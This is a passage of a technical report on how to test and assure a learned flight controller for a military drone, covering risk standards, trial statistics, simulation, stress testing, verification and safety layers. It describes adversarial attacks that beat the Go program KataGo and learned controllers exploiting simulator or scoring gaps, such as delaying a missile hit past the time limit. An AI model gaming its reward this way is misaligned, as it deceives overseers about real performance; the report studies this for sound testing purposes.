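| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

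A probability means little unless the programme states whether it applies per turn, per flight, per flying hour or over the life of one aircraft. If the example fleet makes 10,400 flights a year with one defensive turn on each, it would lose about ten drones a year at a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 turns, and one drone in about 96 years at 1 in a million. The Remote row covers that whole range, so the matrix can give both rates the same risk level. To distinguish them, a programme has to write the crash rate itself into its requirement.

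*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) states that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine "at best" and cannot be based on historical data. The programme therefore assesses how much control the software has over the hazard instead of estimating that probability. It first identifies the hazard and assigns a control category, then combines the category with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, and carries out the analysis and testing that the index requires.

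In MIL-STD-882E, software in control category 1, "autonomous", can cause the mishap with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention. In category 2, "semi-autonomous", an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. Category 3 software needs a person or another system to complete its command and has redundant protection, category 4 software only informs an operator, and category 5 software has no effect on safety. "Autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" have different meanings in Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by who selects the target. The example drone's learned controller is in category 2 for the hazard of hitting the ground, because the safety layer enforces a minimum height. The same controller is in category 1 for the hazard of colliding with other aircraft if nothing on board detects them.

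For a Catastrophic hazard, categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1, the most demanding, under which the programme must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Adding a safety layer that moves the software from category 1 to 2 therefore does not reduce the required work, although it may greatly reduce the danger. For a Critical hazard, the same change removes the need for code analysis.

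Code analysis is hard to apply to a learned controller because a reviewer could check every line of the program that runs the neural network without finding out how the drone turns. The standard's definition of software includes data, so the analysis arguably covers the network's trained weights too, but nobody can tell from reading them how the drone will manoeuvre. A programme that leaves index 1 work undone must record the contribution to risk as High. Its manager then either pays for the work or asks the responsible authority to accept a High risk, in which case a user representative must also agree.

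### Whether a cheap drone can meet a lower standard

The severity scale includes financial loss, so the price of the drone changes the result. Losing a $20 million drone over empty sea is Catastrophic, while losing an $80,000 drone there is Negligible, and the risk would be only Medium even if it happened on one flight in five. The software work required also falls from index 1 to index 4, which requires safety tests but no analysis of the design. An expendable drone may reasonably be held to a lower flight safety standard where only the aircraft is at risk.

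The same flight-safety claim also covers hitting a crewed aircraft or falling on people. Those mishaps are Catastrophic whatever the drone's price, so a programme for cheap drones should split the claim and relax only the part about losing the drone itself. A low price doesn't justify relaxing the targeting claim either, because Directive 3000.09 ties the rigour of testing to the consequences of an unintended engagement, and a cheap drone's warhead can still kill the wrong people. For containment, the harm depends on what lies beyond the boundary and whether the drone is armed. An unarmed drone that strays over open ocean does little harm, but an armed one that strays over a town is dangerous whatever its price.

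The effectiveness requirement is the most flexible. If an $80,000 drone survives half of all missile shots, each shot costs its owner $40,000 on average. A $20 million drone that survives 80% of shots costs its owner $4 million per shot. A commander could sensibly buy the cheaper drone even though its evasive turn works less often, as long as enough drones get through to do the job.

Cheap drones can also need a stricter standard, because armed forces buy them in large numbers. Suppose a drone accidentally kills someone once in a million flights. A fleet that makes 10,400 flights a year would then cause about one death a century, and a fleet 100 times as large would cause about one a year. To keep the larger fleet's yearly deaths down to the smaller fleet's level, each flight would have to be 100 times safer.

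### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the drone fails each trial with probability $p$, and one trial does not affect the next. It passes a single trial with probability $1-p$ and passes $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers want a drone that fails at the forbidden rate to have no more than a 5% chance of slipping through, so they set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

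and round up. For $p = 1/100$, the top of the fraction is −2.996 and the bottom is −0.01005, which gives 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. For small $p$, dividing 3 by $p$ comes close enough.

Engineers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a drone at or above the forbidden rate would pass such a test at most one time in 20. A drone that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below that rate, because that chance also depends on how likely the drone was to be below it before the test.

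If the test plan allows one failure, the drone can pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one. The equation becomes

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

and the number of trials rises by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
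| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Testers have to choose the column before they start. If they plan 2,995 clean trials, see one failure and then carry on to 4,740, a drone that fails once in 1,000 turns has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%. If the developer retrains the controller to remove the fault, the count restarts at zero because the earlier trials tested an old version, unless testers can justify carrying that evidence over.

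A test that allows no failures can also reject good drones. A drone that fails once in 10,000 turns has a tenth of the failure rate that the flight-safety requirement allows, yet it has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. A developer who wants to pass reliably has to build a drone far better than the requirement or run a longer test that allows a few failures.

The effectiveness claim needs far fewer trials, because it allows failures. If the drone survives and resumes its mission in 87 of 100 encounters, the result supports a success rate of at least 80% at 95% confidence. A drone with a true success rate of 90% would reach 87 in about seven out of eight such tests, but one with a true rate of 85%, which also meets the requirement, would do so in only about a third of them.

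### Small flight campaigns and chosen test points

Flight campaigns often include far fewer trials than the table requires. Suppose a safety layer works in 14 flight tests out of 14. Solving the formula for $p$ gives $1 - 0.05^{1/14}$, or about 0.19, so the result rules out only failure rates above about 19%. A system with a 10% failure rate would still have a 23% chance of passing all 14 tests. The tests show that the safety layer can work, but they are too few to show whether it fails once in 100 times or once in 10,000.

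Even the 19% assumes that testers drew the 14 conditions at random from the drone's operating conditions. Flight testers rarely do this, because they begin with gentle cases, use round heights and speeds, and avoid combinations that could destroy the aircraft. Suppose the system always fails under one combination of conditions, such as low speed and a late warning, which makes up 15% of what the drone will meet. Fourteen random tests would have about a 90% chance of including that combination at least once, but if the team chose 14 tests that all excluded it, they would never find the fault, however often they repeated them.

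Testing at chosen points works well when engineers understand the physics. Tate and Sparrow use the example of a car tyre. Engineers cannot test it on every combination of surface, temperature and bend, but they know which factors matter and that grip changes smoothly between most test points, so a few well-placed tests can represent the rest. The method also works only if there are not too many important factors and testers know in advance where performance changes sharply. Tate and Sparrow argue that autonomous systems will generally not meet all of these conditions. A learned controller may turn left at one closing speed and right at a slightly higher one, and testers cannot tell from its design where the switch happens.

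To draw trials at random, testers must first assume how often each missile type, range and height will occur in service. In war the enemy controls part of that mix and will look for the cases in which the turn fails. A failure rate from random trials therefore holds only for the assumed mix of attacks, and the test report should state that mix beside the number. Testers who deliberately choose trials to look for faults usually find them faster than they would by chance, but they cannot use this formula to turn the results into a failure rate.

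### Why testing alone cannot show very rare failures

Three million clean turns are impractical to fly, because the whole example fleet would need about 29 years at ten turns per flight. In simulation, 100 computers running in real time would finish in about nine days at 25 seconds a turn. But those trials measure failures in the simulation, and an error in the model of the aircraft or the missile would be present in every trial and go undetected.

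Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. Airliner designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure.

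Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which might seem to shorten testing, still need too much of it. These models fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures as a team fixes faults, then extend the curve into the future. The curve is even less trustworthy for a learned controller, because retraining can change every trained number and introduce faults that the earlier gaps do not reflect.

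The other shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of two parts. Suppose the learned controller heads for the ground in fewer than 1 in 100 turns, and the safety layer fails to save the drone in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. Together they would lose the drone in fewer than 1 in 100,000 turns. Testers could support the two rates with 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take about 300,000. If each rate is shown with 95% confidence, confidence in the product may be as low as 90%. The multiplication is valid only if the safety layer's trials begin from the situations this controller creates. If testers use ordinary dives but the controller produces inverted, spinning ones, the 1 in 1,000 rate no longer applies. Butler and Finelli challenged a similar assumption by designers of fault-tolerant software, that separately written programs fail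 independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a compatible conclusion from the side of what society demands. The required dependability often lies near or beyond the limits of current methods, and more often because nobody can demonstrate it than because nobody can build it. A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

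$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 14 clean tests, the chance of another 14 is 15/29, or 52%. The chance of matching a clean run is about even at any scale, so after a million clean turns, the chance of another clean million is still about 50%.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of software reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

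Reliability figures are still useful. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He concluded that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and that a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This concern applies to MIL-STD-882E, which sets tasks for software instead of a failure rate. A programme can complete every task and still not know whether its drone loses one turn in 50 or one in 5,000, though it could find out by running a few thousand trials.

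### When earlier evidence can reduce the number of trials

The usual reply to the argument from rarity is that testers almost always know something about the system before trials begin. They may have a mathematical proof about part of the software, or a long record with the same component. A Bayesian calculation can take this earlier evidence into account because it combines a stated degree of belief with new results.

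Suppose that before the flight-safety trials, independent reviewers put an 80% probability on the system being free of the relevant faults, so that it never fails in this way. They assign the other 20% to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse. How many clean trials bring that 20% down to 5%? A system that fails once in 1,000 turns passes $n$ trials with probability $0.999^n$, so the reviewers need

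$$\frac{0.2\times 0.999^n}{0.2\times 0.999^n+0.8}\le 0.05$$

This gives 1,558 trials, about half of the 2,995 in the table. (The two figures answer slightly different questions, since 1,558 leads to a probability that the system is bad and 2,995 limits the chance that a bad system passes.)

The saving depends heavily on what the 80% stands for. If the reviewers believe only that the system is slightly better than required, with a failure rate of 0.9 in 1,000, then clean trials barely separate the good case from the bad one. The reviewers would need about 15,600 clean trials, and a system with that rate would almost certainly fail before completing them. Evidence that a whole class of fault is absent therefore reduces the number of trials far more than a general impression that the drone flies well. Learned controllers rarely come with such evidence, but a small, fixed safety layer might come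 with a proof that it always commands a climb below a set height. That proof holds only if the layer's sensors and the aircraft behave as it assumes.

The calculation must also account for doubt about the earlier evidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) treat an expert's confidence in a reliability claim as part of the claim, because nobody can assert one with certainty. If an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 and can say nothing about the remaining 1%, the cautious assumption is that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure on the next trial is then about 1 in 100, almost all of it from the expert's doubt.

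If a programme wants credit for earlier evidence, its reviewers should therefore write down their probabilities before they see the new trials, and they should not count the same simulator runs as both prior evidence and trials. The earlier evidence should cover the same operating conditions. It should also concern the same software, or the programme should explain why the differences do not matter. People who do not profit from the drone's sale should set the numbers or at least challenge them. An optimistic developer can easily reach a starting belief of 95%, and the formula then requires no trials.

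Such evidence can last longer if mission software is kept separate from safety-critical flight systems. The trade outlet Executive Gov reports that two Air Force reference designs do this, so that the service can update the mission software without affecting airworthiness. On such an aircraft, the evidence for flight safety could remain valid through many updates that change only effectiveness. The example drone benefits less, because its learned controller moves the control surfaces directly. Its service record also builds up slowly, because the fleet makes only about 1,600 flights in the eight weeks between releases. Even with a turn on every flight and no failures, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 530 before the next release.

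## Testing the learned behaviour in simulation

Simulation allows a very large number of trials, but it reveals only failures that occur with the physics and enemies its builders included. Testers therefore first check the simulator against flight data, then run random engagements, search deliberately for failures, train opponents to beat the controller, and inspect the highest-scoring runs. Mathematical proof can replace some of this testing, but so far only for small networks and narrow questions.

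### Checking the simulator against flight data

Testers record a real aircraft's control commands and its motion, feed the same commands into the simulator, and compare the two motions. Suppose the example drone takes 1.3 seconds to roll into its turn in flight but 1.0 second in the simulator. A missile flying at 800 metres a second covers 240 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds. A controller that learned to turn at the last moment could therefore evade every simulated missile but turn too late to save the real drone.

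Before comparing the simulator with real flights, the programme should decide how much error it can accept, based on the claim being tested. Errors in the height lost during a turn matter most for avoiding the ground, and errors in the timing of the roll matter most for avoiding a missile. Engineers should also keep some flights out of the data they use to tune the simulator, so that they can check it against flights it wasn't tuned to match, just as testers withhold test data from developers.

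A learned controller may fly in ways that nobody has collected data on. Measurements from ordinary turns are of little use for simulating a left turn that begins with a bank to the right, like the one flown in Have Remy. Testers therefore have to find out which speeds, angles and loads the trained controller uses and collect flight data for those. A retrained version may use different ones.

The missile model is harder to check than the aircraft model because testers generally cannot test the enemy's missiles directly and must rely largely on intelligence estimates. They should therefore run each engagement with several plausible missiles, including some that are faster or more agile than the best estimate, and report the worst result as well as the average.

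A simulator that is adequate for testing one behaviour can be useless for testing another. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) used an F-16 simulation in which the aircraft flew straight and level and only its airspeed and engine response changed. This suits their study of speed control, but the same simulation could not test a defensive turn.

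### Running random engagements

Next, testers draw missile types, ranges, heights and sensor faults at random from the operating conditions and count the failures. The previous section gives how many runs are needed to support a claim, but choosing how often each situation should appear is harder.

Tests of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for civil aircraft, show how much the choice of simulated encounters matters. The system warns pilots about converging aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists results for the same version of ACAS X on several sets of simulated encounters. In a set of about six million, drawn from a model of US air traffic based on radar records, it had 1.7 near collisions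 per 10,000 encounters. In another set of 100,000, it had 187 per 10,000, more than 100 times the rate.

Radar records can't show how a future enemy will shoot, so a combat programme has to invent the mix of attacks it simulates. It should report results separately for each missile type, range and direction, so that a commander who expects a different mix can recalculate the average.

Starting every run from calm, level flight also hides problems, because a second missile may arrive while the drone is still turning away from the first. Cilan and colleagues tested their aerobatic controllers by running one manoeuvre after another, so that each began at the speed and attitude at which the last one ended. The controllers flew about as well this way. The team trained them on models of the F-16 and the Hurjet, a Turkish jet trainer, and had similar success with 27 further flight paths drawn up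 by pilots. However, the study compares flown paths with intended ones and gives no failure rates, so it does not show whether a loop goes wrong once in ten attempts or once in 10,000.

### Searching for failures with adaptive stress testing

Random simulation runs rarely produce the combination of events that causes a rare failure. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for such combinations. The search program controls the events around the system under test and gets a higher score when the system fails. Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it.

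1. The team built a simulator with two aircraft, each with sensors, a copy of the ACAS X software, and a pilot who obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.
2. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision and recorded how close the aircraft came in every run.
3. At each simulated second, the search program picked a seed, which is a number that fixes a simulator's random draws. The seed determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The search needed no access to the inside of ACAS X.
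4. Each run received a score based on whether it failed, how close it came and how likely its events were.
5. The program stored its choices as a branching tree, returned more often to branches with high scores, and tried new seeds from there. After 2,000 rounds it returned the best run, which engineers could replay exactly from its list of seeds.

The score has three parts:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

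Here $R_E$ is a large reward, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft, and $p$ measures how likely the events of that step were. The distance term gives a miss by 600 feet a better score than a miss by two miles, which guides the search towards failures. The last term steers it towards plausible failures. Suppose one failure needs three events that each have a 1 in 10 chance, and another needs a single event with a 1 in 100,000 chance. With natural logarithms, the first loses 6.9 points and the second 11.5, so the first scores higher. It would also occur 100 times as often.

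Lee and colleagues' search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft cases with the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to a conflict and the search then selected unfavourable chance events. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the system is safe, because it may have missed one.

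Engineers need the examples themselves. In one, two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the instruction to climb sent the aircraft that was now lower up towards the other. In some three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages led ACAS X to give all three pilots the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

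The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side on the same seeds, and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. Although ACAS X is safer overall, the search found 28 runs, from 2,700 starting positions, in which it failed and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. A programme that retrains its controller every eight weeks could use the same comparison to look for situations in which a new release fails and the previous one did not.

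For combat, the search should apply the likelihood term, $\log p$, to weather and faults but not to the enemy's decisions. Engineers can estimate the probability of a gust or a sensor error, but an enemy who has found a good shot will repeat it, however rare it was in the test scenarios.

### Training opponents to beat the controller

Suppose the example drone survives 95% of missiles from the front, 90% from the side and 40% from behind. If the test mix is 60% front, 30% side and 10% behind, the average is 57 + 27 + 4 = 88%, which meets the 80% requirement. Once the enemy learns to shoot only from behind, survival falls to 40%, even though the drone hasn't changed. Testers would see this weakness in the separate results for each direction, but they would miss one that depends on a combination of conditions they never tried. To find such weaknesses, they can train an opponent solely to beat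 this controller.

The clearest evidence that training an attacker can expose weaknesses in a learned system comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Most Go programs learn by playing against themselves, but the team trained its attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run the copy's network on any position without seeing its weights.

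The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, after only 0.13% of KataGo's training effort. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the repaired program. They trained a new attacker against that program, and it led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captured. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo looked ahead far enough to play much better than any human. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

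Both attackers lose to amateurs, so an opponent can be poor at the game in general and still be the most dangerous one for a particular controller. A series of wins against expert pilots therefore does not rule out this kind of weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions with the ring attack under way. This stopped the existing attacker, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and their own defence, which alternated attack and repair for nine rounds (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each program. The more search steps a program takes before a move, the further it looks ahead and the harder it is to beat.

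| Program under attack | Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None against the ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 512 | 91%, with a new trick |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on the newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
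| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |

The last attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to create the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the weakness comes from training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play the way it does.

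It is uncertain how much of this applies to drones. The Go attackers could run a copy of their target as often as they liked, while an enemy would first have to recover or steal the drone's controller. A missile also has to obey physics, so some weaknesses may be impossible to exploit. But a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. An enemy pilot might learn from recordings of air battles in the same way. The Go results show that a program can perform very well on average and still have a weakness that opponents can exploit easily and reliably, but they don't show how many drone controllers have such a weakness.

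For the example drone, testers would freeze the controller and let an attacker choose how many missiles to fire, when and from where, rewarded only for hits. Some attackers should start from scratch and others from earlier successful ones. After every repair, the testers should train new attackers that have never met the intermediate versions, as Tseng and colleagues did, because a defence nearly always works against the attack it was built for. They should report the number of attackers and how much each one practised along with the result, since an enemy with more practice might do better. For example, they might report that ten attackers with a million practice shots each could not push survival below 70%.

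Training an attacker takes a lot of computation, so testers should start with searches that need less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such search, MADRID, which looks for situations that defeat a trained program without training an opponent. It works on any type of controller.

### Inspecting the runs with the highest scores

A controller can score well by flying well, or by exploiting a gap in the scoring or an error in the simulator. For instance, if every simulated engagement stops after 25 seconds, a controller can earn the reward for survival by delaying the missile's impact until the 26th second.

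Testers should replay the highest-scoring runs and check which scoring rules produced the points. They should look for motion that no aircraft could achieve, such as gaining height and speed at the same time with the engine idling. They can also repeat the runs with a longer time limit, shorter calculation steps or a second, independently built model of the aircraft. If the score falls sharply, the controller was relying on quirks of the original simulation.

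DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, the 2020 tournament that Lockheed Martin's controller entered, show why a winning record needs this kind of inspection. DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulated arena (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). In the first round, software from eight teams fought five opponents that the laboratory had written (Host, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*). Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament, and DARPA (2020) lists Lockheed Martin in the top four.

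On 20 August 2020, Heron's software beat a human F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", by five matches to none. The pilot had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. If the five matches were independent, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the software would beat him at least about 55% of the time. The matches also gave him very little time to look for a weakness, whereas the Go attackers trained on enormous numbers of games.

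The conditions also favoured the software in other ways. Like Lockheed Martin's controller, it had perfect information about both aircraft. A weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event told Aviation Today (2020) that this never happens in a real battle. The pilot sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, although this spared him the physical strain of hard turns. Aviation Week's *DARPA* adds that because hits were scored with a cone instead of a gun, the software did not have to be trained when to pull a trigger, for which there was very little data.

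Heron's software won many of its matches by turning straight towards its opponent, firing head-on and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity notes that US training rules normally forbid pilots to face each other directly or come within 500 feet. The rules prevent accidents, and they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The simulation left out the safety bubble that training standards require around each aircraft, so these passes broke none of its rules.

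The head-on attack may still be a good tactic for a drone with no pilot to lose. But an error of 100 feet in locating the other aircraft could turn a 100-foot pass into a collision. Testers could settle whether the tactic is sound by repeating the matches with realistic sensor errors and debris. The Next Web (2020) reports that DARPA's programme manager also suspected the software might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". He offered no proof, and the sources here describe no test that would confirm it.

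### What mathematical verification proves

Testing covers only the situations that someone or something tries. Mathematical verification can cover every input in a stated range, including those that nobody has tried. A toy network shows how. Let $d$ be the distance to another aircraft in kilometres, and let the network command a turn whenever this score is above zero:

$$\text{score}=2\max(0,\,3-d)-\max(0,\,d-1)$$

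The aim is to prove that the network commands a turn at every distance from 0 to 2 km. Up to 1 km, the second part is zero and the score is $2(3-d)$, which is at least 4. From 1 to 2 km, the score is $7-3d$, which is at least 1. The network therefore commands a turn at every distance in the range, which no number of test runs could prove.

The proof splits the problem into cases according to whether each $\max$ term is zero. Two terms give at most four cases. A network with three layers of 50 has 150 terms and up to $2^{150}$ cases, or about $10^{45}$. Verification programs can rule out most cases without checking them one by one, but the work still grows very quickly with the size of the network.

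The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which can also tell an aircraft to turn. Its instructions come from a table that takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after heavy reduction, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verification program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. But the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size, which in practice limits Reluplex to small networks or small regions of the input.

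Such a proof concerns the network's output at one instant. It does not show that the sensors measured the distance correctly, that the aircraft carried out the command, or that the turn prevented a collision. To prove that the example drone's turn defeats a missile, engineers would have to follow 1,250 successive commands over 25 seconds, and the motion of both drone and missile, for every choice open to the enemy. Researchers have proved that simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X avoid collisions over time. However, Christensen and colleagues report that a comparison of verification methods for this kind of problem found none that was both complete and able to handle large systems.

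Their own 2026 study instead uses what they call a safety net. They checked the networks' instructions against the correct ones at every point on a grid of distances, angles, heights and speeds, about 2.2 million points for horizontal manoeuvres and 36.5 million for vertical ones. In the best designs, the networks were right at 97% or more of the points, and a small table supplied the correct instruction for the rest. The combined system is therefore correct at every grid point, and it fits on current flight hardware. It isn't guaranteed to be correct between grid points, where a real aircraft will nearly always be. In the horizontal version, both aircraft also fly at a fixed 200 feet a second.

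This method also requires a table of correct answers, which exists for collision avoidance but not for a combat turn. A programme could still prove narrow facts about a small learned controller, for example that it never commands full nose-down below a certain height. The proof would have to be repeated after retraining because it applies to only one set of trained weights.

### A statistical guarantee in an F-16 simulation

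When a proof isn't feasible, a statistical method may still put a limit on error. Beirami and Islam trained a controller to hold an F-16 at a commanded speed by setting its throttle. They then added a filter that predicted the speed one step ahead and adjusted the throttle if the aircraft might miss the commanded speed.

The filter's guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a range around each forecast. Suppose engineers collect 99 prediction errors from earlier runs and sort them from smallest to largest, and the 70th is 4 feet per second. If the next forecast is 500 feet per second, the method gives a range of 496 to 504. Ranges built this way contain the true speed at least 70% of the time. Beirami and Islam used a 70% level.

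The hardest of the four test cases combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, added noise and delay, and a change in commanded speed partway through. The aircraft had to stay within 2% of the commanded speed for the last five seconds. The learned controller managed this in 12 of 20 runs on its own, in 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes, and in 19 with the conformal filter.

The improvement from 12 to 19 successes is unlikely to be luck, but chance could produce a gap as large as that between 15 and 19 about once in 11 such comparisons. Nineteen successes in 20 runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is at least about 78%. The method does not guarantee the measured 95% success rate, because its 70% guarantee applies to single forecasts and the engineers calibrated it in normal conditions. Extended versions of conformal prediction allow for conditions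 that differ from those used in calibration by a limited amount, but an enemy in combat has good reason to exceed that limit.

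## Limiting the manoeuvre in flight with an independent safety layer

A safety layer can preserve part of the evidence for a learned controller when retraining puts that evidence in doubt. If engineers can show that the layer keeps the aircraft above a minimum height whatever the controller commands, they don't have to show this again for each retrained version. This holds only while the layer has correct measurements, an accurate model of the aircraft and enough room to act, and only for limits that a simple program can check.

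### From Simplex to the F-16's ground-collision system

A sorting program is a simple example of the idea. An untested program sorts a list of numbers, and a short, verified program checks that the result is in order and contains the same numbers as the original. If the check fails, the verified program discards the result and sorts the original list by a slow but proven method. The final list is therefore always correct, however often the untested program is replaced.

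An aircraft can't undo a dive, so the check has to come early enough for the backup manoeuvre to work. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented a design for control systems of this kind in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex so that engineers could safely change software while a system was running, which is close to the problem of a retrained drone. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as switching between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers trust, to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second. The two controllers need not do the same job, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to learned controllers. The example drone's backup manoeuvre has to level the wings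 and climb, but it doesn't have to defeat a missile.

The US Air Force already uses such a layer on its F-16s, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in that aircraft, partly because hard turns can make a pilot black out or lose orientation. The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then gives control back once the flight path is clear of nearby ground. The pilot is the unverified part of this system, and the layer works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying.

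A short calculation shows how early such a layer has to act. Suppose the example drone is diving at 30° and 800 feet a second, so it loses 400 feet of height every second. Rolling the wings level takes one second. The drone then pulls up at 5 g, meaning that its wings produce five times its weight in lift. Gravity cancels about 1 g of that, which leaves 4 g to bend the path upwards:

$$\text{height lost}=400\times 1+\frac{800^2}{4\times 32.2}\,(1-\cos 30^\circ)\approx 400+666=1{,}066\text{ feet}$$

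A drone 1,000 feet above its minimum height is too low to recover from this dive without breaking the limit, but in level flight at the same height it would be in no danger. The safety layer therefore has to use the drone's predicted path as well as its current height.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM turned this design into F3269, a civil standard for uncrewed aircraft. It began as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), and the current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). At that time, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with software too complex for the usual methods. A military programme can choose to adopt the standard.

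F3269 calls the unverified software a "complex function". In the example drone, this is the learned controller, and the designer builds four verified parts around it.

| Part in F3269 | What it does | In the example drone |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other parts use it | Compares heights from air pressure and satellite navigation |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is heading for a limit and selects the source of commands | Predicts the lowest point of a recovery that starts now |
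| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects either the learned controller or the backup to the flight controls |
| Recovery function | Flies the backup manoeuvre | Levels the wings and climbs |

The designer sets two boundaries. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, is normal and starts the backup manoeuvre. If the drone crosses the outer one, the safety layer has failed. The gap between them has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For example, a monitor might average the last five height readings to smooth out noise. At ten readings a second, the average lags by about 0.2 seconds, and the diving drone loses another 80 feet in that time.

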